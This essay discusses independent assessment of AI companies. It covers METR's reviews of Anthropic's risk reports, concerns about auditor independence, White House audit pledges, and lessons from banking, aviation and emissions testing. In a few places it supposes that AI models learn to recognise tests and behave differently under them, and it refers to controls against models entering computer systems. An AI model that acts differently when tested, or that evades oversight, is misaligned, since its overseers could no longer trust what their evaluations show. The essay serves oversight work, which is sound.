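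How much an assessor can see depends on what the company agrees to. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for an evaluation in September and relied mostly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit the published summary.

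An assessor can find a weak argument even with limited access. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, says that Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. Anthropic had based that conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

春夏冬 (2026) reports in the Japanese press that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors have, and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risk. This access helped METR more than it helped the public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR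 could still state its main conclusions and describe what was missing. In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust the assessor, so the assessor's independence matters more. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a workplace with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared evaluators who work inside AI companies with the supervisors whom regulators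 place inside banks, but Gyges replies that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Gyges is right about METR's authority. The concern about its independence is a good reason for caution, although METR has now published several conclusions that Anthropic cannot have welcomed.

A company can also change the standard that assessors apply. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Whoever is right, an assessor should keep the earlier versions and report how the company would have done against each.

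### The December deadline for AI companies

Six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The accord they signed with President Trump in September contained no dates, though The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes it as including independent audits. On 3 December the White House announced that each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the end of the year, the companies will also announce how they plan to introduce technical controls, partly to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.

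Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before there are standards to audit against. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitments Stan lists do not specify what the auditors may see or whether they can publish their findings.

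A more basic problem is that nobody has settled what an AI safety audit should check, so an AI auditor, unlike a financial auditor, may have to decide this first. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks outside evaluators are valuable but worries that talk of "auditing" is premature. Companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and training may simply have taught models to do well on tests of their behaviour.

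That is a reason to publish more of the evidence rather than to abandon audits. The companies could start by disclosing who chose the auditor, what the auditor can see, and whether the company can veto or edit the findings. METR already discloses most of this, so it is possible. Paying for a private assessor does not guarantee better results than a government inspection. In 2018 Miranda Lam and colleagues compared US hospitals accredited by private bodies with those inspected by state agencies. Death rates for medical conditions were slightly lower at the accredited hospitals (10.2 against 10.6 percent), and death rates after surgery were almost the same.

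### Which lessons apply to AI

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is much less exceptional than its developers tend to think. They describe six lessons that organisations have failed to learn from past disasters, and the ones about people apply to AI with little change. For example, risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test that showed that rising interest rates would endanger its bonds. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and collapsed about two and a half years later. An AI company could just as easily revise a test after a bad result, so an assessor should ask to see every test that the company changed after a failure.

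The habit of blaming the last person involved also persists after automation. When an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the woman. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An assessor can look for such roles by dividing reviewers' time by their caseload. A person who must approve 400 claims in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is too little time to read the documents.

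Kroll and colleagues' best example of a remedy is *site reliability engineering*, a software industry practice developed by Google. Managers agree in advance how much failure a service may have, which is called its *error budget*. A target of 99.9 percent availability, for example, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If a service uses up its budget, engineers delay new features until it is reliable again. Managers can override this rule, but they have to explain why afterwards. An insurer could set a similar budget for wrong refusals, but it would need regular audits to know how many it had made.

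Lessons that rely on a stable system apply less well to AI. The shuttle's booster joints kept the same basic design from flight to flight, so damage on one flight was evidence about the next. An AI company may replace its model every few months, and the count of clean checks restarts with each new version. As Kroll and colleagues mention, software has the advantage that its tools record every version automatically. Companies seldom record their reasons for each change as carefully, and an assessor needs both the versions and the reasons.

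Physical tests also work only if the thing being tested behaves as it normally does. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. An AI model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so an assessor cannot rule this out by asking the engineers. Comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in a sample of its real work is a better check.

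The value of many watchers is the lesson that transfers worst to automated systems. The dozen people who listen for mistakes on an aircraft carrier have different training and stand in different places, so one may notice what another misses, but a dozen copies of the same model are likely to miss the same thing. Companies that rely on the same software can also fail together. In July 2024 a faulty update to one security program crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines, banks and hospitals lost their systems on the same morning.

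Suppose 20 insurers share a reserve of handlers large enough to help two of them at a time, and each insurer's claims system fails on 1 percent of days. If the failures are independent, three or more insurers will need help on the same day about once in 1,000 days. If all 20 use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the reserve will be too small on one day in 100, and 18 insurers will get no help that day. An assessor should therefore ask which model the other insurers use before counting the shared handlers as part of an insurer's fallback capacity.
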